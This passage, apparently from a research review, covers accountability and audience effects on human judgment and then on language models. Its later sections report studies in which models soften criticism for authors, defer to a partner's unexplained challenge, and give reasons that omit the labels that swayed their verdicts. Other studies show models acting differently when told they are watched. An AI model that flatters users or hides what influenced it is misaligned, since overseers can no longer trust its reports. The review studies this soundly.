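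The tournament's process group was an intermediate case. Its members knew the guidelines but not the exact formula for their scores, and the raters saw their reasons but not their probabilities. This made it harder to get a good rating by agreeing with the rater's forecast, though raters must often have been able to infer the probabilities from the reasons.

Patil and colleagues also doubt the view's central claim. They suspect that the choice between process and outcome accountability matters less than how much respect it conveys. People accountable for their method often expected an interview about their thinking, which may have made them feel valued, while people accountable for outcomes sometimes got only a bonus. If they are right, people's opinion of the listener matters a great deal, and so does what they believe the listener thinks of them. A fair test would tell only some people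 the audience's opinion and, within each group, make only some answer for their method. The experiments above don't do this, so they can't show that what people must justify matters *more* than who is listening.

Outcomes do have one advantage over any human audience, because flattery can't change them. A forecaster who predicts a North Korean missile test can't make it happen, and can't improve a Brier score by guessing what the researchers would like to hear. This advantage is lost if the people being judged can alter the record, as the teachers did.

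Reviewers also see only some of the outcomes of their decisions. If an inspector approves a faulty bridge design, the fault may eventually show, but if she rejects a sound one, nobody builds it, so nobody learns that she was wrong. Judging her on visible outcomes would therefore punish missed flaws but not false alarms, which gives her a reason to object more often without getting better at telling sound designs from faulty ones. Her employer could avoid this by mixing in some designs already known to be sound or faulty and scoring her on both kinds of error.

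## Whether the effect holds for professionals

Most of what psychologists know about accountability comes from studies of students. Aleksovska, Schillemans and Grimmelikhuijsen (2019), in *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, reviewed 266 experiments from 211 articles published between 1970 and 2016. According to Thomas Schillemans's later *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes*, about 83% of this research took place in laboratories and 73% used students, mostly on tasks that don't resemble real jobs.

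The review found that accountability has many good effects on individual decisions. It reduces many biases, though it makes some others worse. The most common good effect is that accountable people take longer to decide. This is a sign of effort, so it fits equally well with the view that people criticise their own reasoning and the view that they merely work harder.

The effects were consistently larger among students than among professionals. Students may be more compliant than other people, in which case laboratory studies exaggerate the effect of accountability. Or professionals may already be careful because they constantly have to justify their work, as Kennedy suspected of auditors. If so, accountability may matter a great deal to them even though a short experiment barely shows it.

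Researchers have studied professionals, and the review's supplement lists at least a dozen experiments on auditors alone. But most experiments on professionals compare people who have to justify themselves with people who don't. Far fewer test the effect of knowing what the audience thinks.

### Regulators and judges

Schillemans adapted Tetlock's mock murder trial for people who judge organisations for a living. The new case, about a bankrupt organisation, resembled several real ones in Dutch housing, education and health care, but Schillemans set it in Germany to avoid the details of Dutch law. Participants had limited time to read the evidence and could not take notes or go back to reread it.

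Schillemans ran the experiment on 86 students taking a public policy course, 77 regulators attending professional training, and 85 judges and other legal professionals. The students and regulators in the accountable condition read, among other information, that an outside expert or the organisation itself would assess their judgment. Some of them missed or ignored this, and accountability made no difference to any measure in either group. For the judges and other legal professionals, Schillemans made the announcement much harder to overlook. Those in the accountable condition expected to explain themselves face to face to their peers and to professors at the workshop.

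This time accountability helped judges and lawyers recall more of the evidence correctly (F = 7.42, p = .008) and make fewer errors (F = 5.11, p = .027). F compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. If the accountable and unaccountable groups were about the same size, the differences were roughly 0.6 and 0.5 standard deviations. That is a respectable effect on people who weigh evidence every day, although real regulators can consult files and so depend less on memory.

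In the abstract, Schillemans also credits accountability with the "absence of recency bias", but the evidence for this is weaker. Among the students and regulators, those who read the incriminating evidence last judged the chief executive more harshly, and the effect was slightly stronger among the regulators. But these were the two samples in which the accountability announcement had failed. Schillemans also varied the order of the evidence for the judges and lawyers, but in the article's text he reports no test of whether accountability reduced the effect of order on them. On Accountable Governance, a Utrecht University research website, he writes more cautiously that accountability "may improve" these aspects of judgment.

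The students made twice as many errors as the regulators, and only 8% of them made none, compared with almost half of the regulators. Perhaps the case was more familiar to the regulators. But the order of the evidence affected them despite their experience, which counts against the idea that professional habits already have the same effect as accountability. Kennedy's auditors had shown no recency effect, so these habits may also differ between professions.

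No replication of Schillemans's experiment from 2023 to 2026 has surfaced. One may exist, but for now the positive result depends on 85 people.

### Did the judges criticise their own reasoning?

Accountability had no significant effect on the judges' and lawyers' reasoning style. Schillemans coded whether participants only listed arguments, often in bullet points, or combined the evidence for and against the chief executive and explained how they had weighed it. Someone preparing for a critic would be expected to do more of this weighing. The accountable participants remembered more and made fewer mistakes without visibly weighing the evidence more, as would happen if accountability only made them pay closer attention.

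However, the measure is crude because it has only two values, while integrative complexity has seven. A judge could also weigh the evidence carefully and then report it in bullet points to save time. Everyone had to give reasons for their advice, whether or not they expected to meet anyone, which may have encouraged some weighing of the evidence in both groups.

The sample was also small for this kind of measure. An experiment with about 42 people in each group has roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of 30 percentage points, and would usually miss a difference of 15 points.

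The 1989 experiment on policy questions might not have shown an effect on this measure either. Students who were accountable to a stranger averaged only about 2 on the complexity scale, where only scores above 3 reflect links between considerations. If accountability mostly gets people to notice more considerations, a measure of the links between them will not detect the change.

Schillemans's result doesn't refute the claim about self-criticism, but it leaves that claim with little support from professionals. The experiment also can't show whether an unknown audience is better than a known one, because presumably nobody in it, including the judges and lawyers, knew what their peers and professors thought of the chief executive.

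### Officials with vague and specific rules

Aleksovska (2021), in *Accountable for What?*, reasoned that a specific rule affects public officials much as knowing their audience's opinion does, because following the rule gives them a ready defence. Officials with only a vague standard have to work out what a critic might accept. Vague standards should therefore produce more effort, and specific ones more consistent decisions.

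In the first of two studies, 151 graduates of Utrecht University's public administration courses, most of them civil servants, chose between three projects to reduce plastic waste. They justified their choice in writing to researchers at the university. Some had to apply detailed criteria, others vague ones, and the rest relied on their professional experience.

Aleksovska measured effort by the time people took and by the length and integrative complexity of their justifications, with complexity scored by software. None of these differed reliably between the groups. As predicted, the group without criteria ranked highest on all three, but it did so on time only when five people who took extremely long were excluded. These people may have left the page open while doing something else. With them included, the group with detailed criteria took the longest. The group with vague criteria was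 predicted to fall between the other two, but it wrote the shortest and least complex justifications.

In the second study, 84 students did the same task in a classroom, knowing that the experimenter would pick someone to explain their choice in front of the others. Students with detailed criteria wrote reliably shorter justifications than students with none. The difference may have little to do with effort, since saying that a project meets the criteria takes few words. The two groups did not differ reliably in time or complexity, or even in whether they thought they had specific criteria to follow.

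The prediction about consistency was less accurate. In both studies, people without criteria agreed with one another more often than people with detailed criteria did, and the difference was reliable.

The studies could have missed a real effect, since Aleksovska put the chance of detecting a medium-sized one at 75% in the first study and 59% in the second. They are also an imperfect test of the difference between known and unknown views. An official who knows that the cheapest project should win still has to find out which one is cheapest, but there is nothing left to find out if the official knows that the minister wants a particular project. The studies are therefore weak evidence against Tetlock's model and offer almost no support for it.

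### Auditors who know what the boss thinks

Auditing is a better field to study, because every audit includes a superior's review of subordinates' work. *Evaluation Apprehension* (Bagley, 2007) reviewed experiments in which auditors answered to a superior whose views they didn't know, and found that accountability mostly improved their work. A few other experiments have varied what auditors knew about the superior's views.

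One of the earliest studies, *The influence of auditors' justification processes on their decisions* (Peecher, 1996), asked auditors how plausible they found a client's explanation for an unusual rise in income. *Accountability, Task Characteristics and Audit Judgments* (Duh, Chang and Chen, 2007) describes the design and results. Peecher encouraged some auditors to use the client's insights, some to be objective and some to be sceptical. When the client had high integrity, auditors in the first group found the explanation more plausible than the others did. When the client had low integrity, the sceptical group found it no less plausible than the others did.

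Duh and colleagues also describe a study by Buchman, Tetlock and Reed, in which auditors decided how to report on a client facing a lawsuit. Those who answered to the client, and knew what the client wanted, chose a clean opinion. Those who answered to a partner known to prefer a qualified opinion, meaning one with a reservation, chose a qualified one.

Neither experiment, as Duh and colleagues describe it, shows what auditors do when they don't know the reviewer's view. *Accountability Demands and the Auditor's Evidence Search Strategy* (Turner, 2001) tested this. Auditors assessed whether a client's customers would pay what they owed. Some had a reviewer who worried about auditors spending time looking for evidence against the client's explanations, some had one who worried about auditors accepting those explanations too readily, and some had one who expressed no particular concern.

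Auditors with a trusting reviewer examined less evidence than either of the other groups, and their search followed the client's account more closely. Auditors who didn't know the reviewer's view generally behaved as if the reviewer were sceptical.

Tetlock's model predicts that auditors with a trusting reviewer will search less, since they can please the reviewer by accepting the client's explanation. It seems to predict the same for auditors with a sceptical reviewer, since they also know their reviewer's view, but agreeing with a sceptic means looking for more evidence. In this task, the auditors' diligence seems to have depended on whether they thought the reviewer would accept the client's explanation. Those who didn't know the reviewer's view apparently assumed that the reviewer wouldn't accept it.

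That assumption probably comes from the profession, which teaches its members to be sceptical. People in other jobs may assume something different about a boss they haven't met. A new salesperson, for example, might guess that the boss wants an optimistic forecast. If so, the effect of an unknown audience depends on how people imagine it, and Turner's result may not hold in professions with other habits.

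Turner measured how auditors searched for evidence, but a longer search doesn't always lead to a better judgment, as the students who read about Robert's tennis showed. Still, an auditor who checks only the evidence the client suggests is unlikely to find anything the client wants to hide.

### When auditors learn the boss's view

Wilks (2002), in *Predecisional distortion of evidence as a consequence of real-time audit review*, asked auditors to judge whether a company could stay in business and varied when they learned a partner's view. Auditors who learned it before evaluating the evidence interpreted individual items as more favourable to that view, and reached judgments closer to it, than those who learned it afterwards.

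This is nearly a comparison of known and unknown audiences, because the second group evaluated the evidence without knowing what the partner thought. The timing of this knowledge affected the final judgment, even though by then the auditors in both groups knew the partner's view and had the same reason to agree with it. If they had only been choosing their words to please the partner, the timing should have made little difference. Early knowledge seems to have affected how they understood the evidence.

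A less interesting explanation is that auditors who had already evaluated the evidence may have felt bound by their evaluations, and so less free to move towards the partner's view. Even then, forming their own view first would have protected them from the partner's influence.

In a second experiment, Wilks asked auditors how they expected subordinates to behave. The auditors expected subordinates to agree with their supervisors, but not to agree more if they learned the supervisor's view earlier. Managers who don't foresee this problem are unlikely to guard against it, and firms were moving towards reviewing audits as they happened, which gives subordinates more chances to learn a supervisor's view early.

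### Do clear tasks protect auditors?

Duh and colleagues suspected that auditors conform only when a task leaves them room to. They recruited 136 auditors from a large accounting firm in Taiwan, who averaged under two years' experience. Some judged a client's explanation for a sharp rise in its profit margin, a task that requires a good deal of interpretation. Others did the more structured task of checking the client's purchasing controls, after learning that two of 32 purchase orders didn't match the invoices.

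The auditors first estimated, from 0 to 100, the likelihood that the client's explanation was right. They then learned that their manager tended to trust the client, wanted objectivity or doubted the client, and gave a second estimate. The averages were:

| Manager's view | Profit margin, first | Profit margin, second | Purchasing, first | Purchasing, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the client | 62.5 | 70.0 | 72.0 | 65.3 |
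| Wants objectivity | 67.3 | 64.6 | 70.6 | 62.5 |
| Doubts the client | 73.1 | 64.6 | 68.0 | 59.3 |

Duh and colleagues focused on how much auditors changed their estimates. On the profit margin, auditors with a trusting manager raised their estimates by 7.5 points and those with a doubting manager lowered theirs by 8.5, a reliable difference. On purchasing, all three groups lowered their estimates by similar amounts. The researchers concluded that auditors conform on loosely structured tasks but not on structured ones.

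The table suggests a problem with this conclusion. The second estimates of auditors with trusting and doubting managers differed by similar amounts on the two tasks, 5.4 points on the profit margin and 6.0 on purchasing, and neither difference is reliable. The contrast between the tasks comes from the first estimates, which the auditors gave before they knew anything about the manager. On the profit margin, the auditors who would later hear about a trusting manager happened to start about ten points lower than those who would hear about a doubting one. Groups that start unusually low or high by chance tend to move back towards the average anyway.

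Duh and colleagues ran an analysis that adjusted for the starting estimates on the profit margin, and report a reliable difference between trusting and doubting managers. But the F value (25.2) is far too large for the p value (.037), so one of them must be wrong. Each group also had only 11 to 16 people. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that clear rules limit how far auditors can bend towards a manager's view, though they may well do so.

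The experiment also included a group of accountable auditors who did not know the manager's view. Duh and colleagues used this group only to check that the manipulation had worked, and did not report the group's estimates. In that check, these auditors felt about as much pressure as those who knew the manager's view.

### When accountability comes and goes

The scrutiny professionals face varies from day to day, so it matters whether good behaviour lasts when scrutiny weakens. *When and Why Bias Suppression Is Difficult to Sustain* (Solomon, Hall and Muir, 2022) examines decisions in which people overrode their own views or interests because they expected to answer for their choices. *Does accountability always work?* (Roddel, 2021) summarises the work for the University of Notre Dame.

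People who had suppressed a bias when they were highly accountable tended to act on it once accountability fell. They thought about what would have happened had they followed their instincts, and regretted not doing so. For example, a manager who passed over a friend while under scrutiny might favour the friend later, when nobody was checking. This surprised the researchers, because people generally like to be consistent.

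Raising accountability from low to high did not have the opposite effect. Managers who had already favoured a friend tended to keep doing so under scrutiny, which looks much like defensive bolstering. An exploratory analysis suggested that pride was the reason, since people who had followed their own views often thought they had been right.

The regret suggests that many people believed all along in the decision they hadn't made. If accountability had shown them the weaknesses in their own reasoning, they should have had little to regret. Their regret fits Tetlock's "elastic-band shifts" better than it fits self-criticism.

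Solomon and colleagues had the advantage of studying real decisions, made by the chief executives of large American companies and by Supreme Court justices who returned to an issue in a later, similar case. But researchers can't randomly assign justices to high or low accountability, and a justice who votes against their politics may be following the law instead of suppressing a bias. The other two studies used managers' memories of their own decisions and imaginary scenarios, and people may not describe themselves accurately in either. None of the studies compared known audiences with unknown ones, so we still don't know whether self-criticism before an unknown audience would last longer.

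### How an unknown audience becomes a known one

Laboratory participants usually expect to meet a stranger once, whereas professionals answer to the same people for months or years. Duh and colleagues point out that auditors often learn what their reviewers prefer just by watching them and talking to coworkers. In a related criticism, Aleksovska argues that Tetlock's model takes too little account of ongoing relationships.

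A professional can work out a superior's views without hearing them stated. Suppose a new auditor thinks that her manager is equally likely to trust clients or to doubt them, which is odds of 1 to 1. A doubting manager, let us say, sends back 60% of the files that accept a client's explanation, while a trusting manager sends back 20%. Each returned file then multiplies the odds that she has a doubting manager by 0.60 / 0.20 = 3. Each file that the manager lets through multiplies them by 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.5. If three of her first four files come back, the odds are:

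3 × 3 × 3 × 0.5 = 13.5 to 1

The auditor can now be about 93% sure that her manager doubts clients. The percentages are invented, but the point doesn't depend on their exact size. Any superior who consistently prefers some conclusions will reveal that preference through ordinary feedback. If the manager had trusted clients, the auditor would have learned just as easily that she could check less carefully.

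Professionals also answer to several people at once, but this doesn't necessarily improve their judgment. In Bagley's experiment with 136 auditors, those who answered to several parties were more anxious about being judged than those who answered to one or none. There was no sign that the anxiety changed how well they did a complex task. In a study of 270 Dutch regulators described on Accountable Governance, Aleksovska and Schillemans found that conflicting demands made the regulators more likely to ask for help and to procrastinate.

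A firm could change reviewers often to delay staff from learning what each reviewer prefers, though they would still learn what the firm as a whole rewards. It could also ask managers to withhold their views on a particular client until the subordinate has written down an assessment of the evidence. Wilks's results suggest that this would help somewhat even if the subordinate hears the manager's view before giving a final verdict.

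## Whether AI reviewers conform to an audience whose views they know

An AI reviewer can learn its audience's views from one sentence in a prompt, whereas an auditor may need months of returned files to learn what a manager wants. The prompt that contains the work may also include the author's hopes, the client's opinion or an earlier reviewer's score. If language models behave like the students in Tetlock's experiments, such details should move their judgments towards the audience's view.

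### Criticism for a stranger and for the author

In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers first asked each model to comment on the narrator's actions as if the narrator were someone other than the user. They worded this request five ways and took the majority verdict. Then they sent each post as the user's own message, with no further instruction.

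In one post, a juror recognised the defendant as someone they had disliked at college, said nothing, and pushed the jury towards a conviction. A model called this highly unethical when discussing the narrator, but told the post's author only that it might have been better to disclose the connection.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 criticised 94% of the narrators, but left out 27.7% of those criticisms when it replied to the author. GPT-5 criticised 71.5% and left out 40.6%. Llama 3.3 criticised 87.5% and left out 46.3%, the highest rate of the seven models. Changes in the other direction were rare. Llama cleared 25 narrators and criticised only one of them when it replied to the author, while Claude cleared 12 and criticised none. Random variation between replies should have produced more changes in that direction.

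Part of the gap may be due to the wording of the requests, since only the first asked for an assessment and a model answering the second may have left out a criticism because nobody had asked for one. The researchers' results on users' moods avoid this problem because they compare replies to the same author with and without a line about how the author had been feeling. Describing the user as lonely raised the share of missing criticisms by an average of 12.9 percentage points, compared with 10.3 for distress and 7.8 for joy. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most sensitive, with increases of 17 to 25 points. Since even joy had an effect, some of the increase may come from including any personal detail about the user, which the experiment didn't test separately.

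The second set of posts contained 400 opinions that the posters expected to be unpopular. The models rarely went from disagreeing with an opinion to endorsing it. More often they found some merit in it or took no position, which Li and colleagues call evasive sycophancy. Negative user moods made this evasion more common. When the prompt described the user as angry, GPT-4o took no position on a further 63% of the opinions it had disagreed with, although that was only about 38 posts. People who answer to two opposed audiences evade questions similarly. An editor might mistake an evasive review for a balanced one.

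Newer models have the same tendency. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and found sycophantic failures in 26% to 64% of 390 conversations designed to provoke them. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found no significant trend in sycophancy among models released since 2024.

### When the prompt gives a superior's opinion

*Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026) is the closest equivalent to the experiments on auditors. Each model played a senior associate at an audit firm and made an estimate, such as how much a manufacturer should set aside for customers who might not pay. The partner in charge, a colleague of equal rank, a reviewer from another firm or the client's finance chief then sent a message calling the estimate too high or too low, without giving a reason. A neutral message only asked the model to confirm or revise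 its figure.

Wang measured how far estimates moved as a percentage of the gap between the client's figure and the audit team's own expectation. The table shows how much further they moved after a challenge than after the neutral message.

| Model | Partner | Colleague | Outside reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.4 | −2.8 | −2.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 11.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 0.3 |
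| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24.1 | −0.9 | 1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.1 | 9.2 | 12.3 |
| Gemma 4, with reasoning | 66.9 | 32.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen 3.8, with reasoning | 22.2 | 12.4 | 29.7 |

Astra's figures are too small to distinguish from zero. The partner's challenge had a reliable effect in nine of the twelve combinations of model and reasoning level, and the colleague's and outside reviewer's challenges each did in seven. The neutral message barely changed the estimates in ten of the twelve, so the models weren't just changing their answers because they were asked twice.

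The GPT-6 models and Claude Opus gave way almost only when the challenger called their estimate too low, which in this task meant moving to the more cautious figure. Conformity to the boss therefore may not fully explain their changes. Sonnet, Haiku, Gemma and the reasoning version of Qwen moved in both directions. The GPT-6 models, Opus and Sonnet never lowered an estimate to suit the client's finance chief, although human auditors sometimes give way to clients. The one-way movement of the GPT-6 models and Opus resembles Turner's finding that auditors who don't know a reviewer's view behave as if the reviewer were sceptical. These models may have learned the profession's caution from what auditors write.

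However, the GPT-6 models' caution didn't reflect careful judgment of the evidence. When they had seen only the client's explanation, they set their estimates at the audit team's expectation, and a challenge rarely moved them beyond it. Most of their movement must therefore have come from cases where signed agreements and other documents had persuaded them to accept a lower figure. In those cases, they went back on documentary evidence because a partner said "too low" without explaining why.

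The experiment has no human participants. It also has no correct estimates for comparison, so it can show that the model's estimates moved but not whether they were wrong. Its neutral message differs from an unknown audience because it doesn't mention any reader to whom the model must justify itself.

The opinion in the prompt may also come from another AI reviewer. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) compared three versions of a grading task. One contained only the question, the answer and the marking criteria, another said that the answer was a revision, and a third added a score that was attributed to an earlier judge but drawn at random. The study found that earlier scores made new ones less independent. The models could not know the score was random, so it was reasonable to give it some weight, but a second review adds little if it partly repeats the first.

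A model can pick up a user's opinion even if the user never states it outright. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), models talked with simulated users who held fixed opinions. When the users asked directly for the model's view, the share of verdicts that matched the user's opinion rose from 22% to 71% over the conversation. Some of this may be honest persuasion, since users also supply arguments as they keep talking. Even so, an AI reviewer that discusses a paper at length with its author probably won't face an unknown audience for long.

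### Six people who agree

Other people's opinions are also information, so someone who changes an answer after hearing six people disagree may have concluded that the others know better. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) tried to separate this influence from the pressure to conform. Four small open-weight models answered questions from three standard tests, then answered again after reading the views of six named people. The researchers used a separate classifier to estimate the probability that each response endorsed a particular wrong answer.

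On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, this probability averaged 14.2% when the models answered again without seeing anyone's views. It rose to 32.6% when all six people gave the wrong answer and fell to 9.0% when all six gave the right one. When the group split three against three, the effect was between these two. Unanimous wrong answers also more than doubled the probability on the other two tests. Unanimous wrong answers seem to have hurt the models more than unanimous right answers helped them, though a probability that starts at 14.2% has much more room to rise than to fall.

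In a separate condition, the same four models read the content as plain text, with nobody's name attached, before answering again. Guerra and colleagues compared the quality of the resulting answers, on a scale from 1 to 5, and divided the difference between the named and unnamed versions into three parts:

difference = repetition + attribution + ½ × authority

Repetition is the effect of reading a claim six times, and attribution is the effect of presenting it as the views of named people. Authority is the effect of giving one of them a title such as "team leader", which the researchers did in half the trials. On a test of school science questions, the calculation is:

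0.022 − 0.149 − ½ × 0.041 ≈ −0.148

Nearly all of the difference came from attribution, which lowered quality by 0.135 on the second test and 0.072 on TruthfulQA. Repetition had almost no effect on any of the tests. So the models were responding to more than the words of the claim, but the effect was small, at no more than 0.15 of a point.

Even this part isn't purely social, because six people who each say "I think" look like six separate pieces of evidence, unlike one sentence printed six times. The figures also average over everything the six people said, right or wrong, so they show that attaching names made answers slightly worse overall, but not how much it added to conformity.

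Six models then graded the answers, once without the six people's views and once with them. Seeing the views changed the grades of identical answers, but not in a consistent direction. On TruthfulQA, Mistral gave higher grades when all six people were right and lower grades when all six were wrong. Gemma, Llama, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the opposite, and Qwen hardly changed.

Conformity could explain the opposite pattern. A grader that sees six people make the same mistake may rate an answer more highly if it repeats that mistake. But the analysis didn't measure whether each answer agreed with the group, so this is a guess.

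These graders also had a limited ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. They gave right answers an average score of 3.91 and wrong ones 2.32 when they didn't have the correct answer, and 4.90 and 1.60 when they did. A reviewer with this limitation has more reason to rely on what others think.

### What the written reasons leave out

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a reviewer's stated reasons reveal this kind of influence, using six older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku. The models chose the better of two texts and briefly explained why. The researchers labelled each text, for example "written in 2025" or "written in 1950", then swapped the labels and asked again. They used 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of stories.

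If a model chooses the first text 65% of the time when that text is labeled new and 35% when it is labeled old, its verdicts have shifted by 30 percentage points. The table gives some of the results.

| Labels | Texts | Model | Shift (points) | Reasons mentioning the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New or old | Explanations | GPT-4o | 30 | 0% |
| New or old | Stories | Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% |
| New or old | Explanations | Qwen3 | 32 | 57% |
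| Educated or uneducated author | Stories | Qwen3 | 74 | 13% |
| Educated or uneducated author | Stories | Llama 3 | 46 | 5.5% |
| Expert or unknown author | Explanations | GPT-4o | 18 | 0% |
| Black or white author | Explanations | Qwen3 | −3 | 46% |

On average, verdicts on stories shifted by about 23 points, but only 2% of the reasons mentioned the label. Verdicts on explanations shifted by 18 points, and 10% of the reasons mentioned it. By contrast, Qwen3 (last row) mentioned the author's ethnicity in almost half its reasons, though the label made little overall difference to its choices. The measure is net, so individual changes may have cancelled out. Labels for the author's gender had little effect, and no model mentioned them.

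Some of these labels are somewhat relevant. A scientific explanation from 1950, for example, may well be out of date. A reviewer could reasonably take the date into account, but a candid one would say so.

The format of the task partly explains the silence, because the models had to give their verdict before their reason. A language model writes its answer in order, so a reason written after the verdict can't have influenced it. The reason may describe how the model reached the verdict, or it may only be a plausible justification for it.

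Asking for the reasoning first may help, but it doesn't remove the gap. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) finds that reasoning reduces sycophancy but can also mask it. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about images, looks for cases where the reasoning shifts toward a user's false claim but the final answer doesn't change. Checking only the answers would miss these cases.

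Bayes' rule shows how little an unmentioned label tells a reader. Suppose an editor thinks it equally likely that a label did or didn't influence a verdict on a story, which is odds of 1 to 1. The written reason doesn't mention the label. If influenced verdicts mention it 2% of the time and uninfluenced ones never do, the new odds are:

1 × (0.98 / 1.00) = 0.98 to 1

The editor's suspicion falls from 50% to 49.5%. This is approximate because the 2% covers all the verdicts, not just the influenced ones, but a rate somewhat higher than 2% would hardly change the conclusion.

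Wang found a similar gap in much newer models. When a model revised its estimate after a challenge, it usually justified the new figure in writing by working it out again from the case materials, and it mentioned the challenger only in a minority of cases. The estimate would look like the model's independent judgment to anyone who read the file later, though it was partly the challenger's. Models that kept their estimates usually did mention the challenge and said that it came without new evidence.

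The better check, modeled on these experiments, is for a firm to give an AI reviewer the same work twice, once with the partner's opinion and once without, and compare the verdicts.

### Approval or evidence

People may conform because they want to be liked or because they think the other person is right. The human experiments on audiences mostly study the first motive. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that much of what looks like a wish to be liked in models is really a belief that the other person is right, and that models give too much weight to any claim in the prompt.

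In one experiment, four frontier models were asked again about factual questions they had answered correctly, this time with a sentence added in favour of a wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when the sentence attributed it to a professor or a textbook than when the user claimed it. When the user and a more credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually chose the source's. The user had slightly more influence than an unnamed friend, so it also mattered a little whether the claim came from the user.

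The researchers then told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's mistaken belief had about the same effect in both cases, whereas a person who agrees only to be liked should agree less in private. The models had understood the difference, since they used it correctly in a separate task where points depended on who received the answer.

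This is good evidence against a simple wish for approval, but it has two limits. The prompt in both conditions said that only correctness would count towards the score, so the user's approval could not improve the score even when the user was watching. Shapira and colleagues also found no consistent sign that this kind of sycophancy shares a mechanism with excessive praise for a user's own work, which is closer to the mistake an AI reviewer might make. The softened criticisms in the Reddit experiment may therefore have another cause.

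In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) found that being watched did affect how models voted in a different task. Six models voted on whether a meeting room should have an apple or a banana. The prompt assigned each model a preference and said that colleagues preferred the other fruit. Four of the six voted with their colleagues more often in a named ballot than in a secret one. GPT-5.1 didn't respond to the named ballot alone, but conformed much more when the prompt said that the vote would count in its performance review.

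The two results may be compatible. Shapira's questions had right answers and the fruit vote didn't, so the models could go along with colleagues without becoming less accurate. They also gave up only a preference that the prompt had assigned them. Perhaps they were producing what an office worker would plausibly do, which they could do without wanting to be liked. Training could also make models conform if graders have rewarded agreement.

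In some messages in Wang's experiment, the partner also mentioned that promotions were coming up and that the associate was the front runner, or the client's finance chief hinted at a job. Averaged over all the models, such hints reduced movement towards the challenger by 5.8 points compared with an irrelevant remark of the same length, whereas an ambitious person might be expected to give way more. The hints also made the models much more likely to report a threat to their independence. The praise in the hints may have reduced movement by itself in several of the models, but there is no sign that the prospect of a reward made any of them more compliant.

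A promise of secrecy removes much of people's reason to conform, but it may have little effect on a model if the audience's opinion is still in the prompt. Leaving that opinion out is probably safer than telling the model that nobody will see its verdict.

Making models less deferential in general can also make them reject correct suggestions. In Shapira and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a credible source, the rates were 27% for Opus and 98% for Sonnet. Half of the credible source's suggestions were correct, so Opus rejected many that it should have accepted. Instructions not to defer to the user also made models less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. An AI reviewer that rarely gives way to authors may therefore ignore an author who points out a real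 mistake in the review.

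## Whether a prompt can stand in for an unknown audience

Leaving the partner's opinion out of a prompt removes a view the model could agree with, but doesn't make the model accountable to anyone. A firm could add that accountability with one sentence, much like what Tetlock's students were told. It would tell the model that an examiner will ask it to justify its verdict, without saying what the examiner thinks.

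A prompt may be able to stand in for an unknown audience because language models learn from text, much of it written by people who expected scrutiny, such as judges, auditors and journal referees. If these people write more carefully than others, mentioning an examiner in a prompt may make careful writing more likely. A prompt can also ask directly for what an unknown audience is supposed to encourage, for example by requesting the strongest objections to a verdict before the verdict.

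The main argument against using a prompt as a substitute for an unknown audience is that the model faces no consequences afterwards. This isn't decisive, because the students face none either if the experimenter cancels their interview. But the students had spent years learning that it is embarrassing to be caught out, and a model in a single conversation has no reputation to lose. The prompt may therefore produce only the style of someone under scrutiny. Style is also easier to learn from text than careful judgment, because a referee's report shows its formal tone and numbered points but seldom the calculations the referee redid or the objections they dropped.

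### A debate under observation

In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) had four copies of GPT-5.2 debate whether artificial intelligence has consciousness. They ran 100 ten-round debates, 20 with each of five prompts. Three prompts told the models that they were being observed, recorded and evaluated, either by university researchers, by an unnamed observer, or by an automated AI system with no humans involved. The fourth said that nobody was observing them. The fifth said that university researchers were the intended audience but weren't monitoring or evaluating anything.

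The researchers measured vocabulary variety by dividing the number of different words by the total number of words, so a 100-word message with 60 different words scores 0.60. They then calculated how much this ratio rose from the first round to the last.

| What the prompt said | Rise in variety | Average message (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers are evaluating | 24.9% | 1,205 |
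| An unnamed observer is evaluating | 24.2% | 1,208 |
| An AI system is evaluating | 22.2% | 1,201 |
| Nobody is observing | 20.6% | 1,198 |
| There is an audience but no evaluation | 17.7% | 1,239 |

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo conclude that monitoring makes vocabulary more varied and an audience makes messages longer. The effect on length is reliable but small, at about 3%. The effect on vocabulary is less certain. Only two prompts differed reliably in vocabulary: the one with university researchers evaluating and the one with an audience but no evaluation. Observed and unobserved debates, the more relevant comparison, differed by about four points, which chance could explain. The prompt with an AI observer didn't differ reliably from any other, so the suggestion that human observers have more effect than automated ones is still a guess.

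The reported replication is also puzzling because the average rise in the two runs matched to the first decimal place in three of the four repeated conditions. Debates varied so much that averages from separate runs of 20 debates should usually differ by a point or two, so the runs may not have been independent.

The experiment didn't measure accuracy, and the debate question has no agreed answer. After reading the messages closely, the researchers judged that observed and unobserved models defended the same positions equally well. The observed models used more numbered points and bold headings. One would expect this if the prompt affected only style. The researchers leave open whether the models learned the style from training text, where formal language appears alongside evaluation, or from human raters who rewarded elaborate answers.

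None of the prompts asked the models to justify anything, so the experiment tested the effect of being watched rather than of accountability. The essay-grading experiments showed that the two can affect people differently.

### Announced consequences and duties

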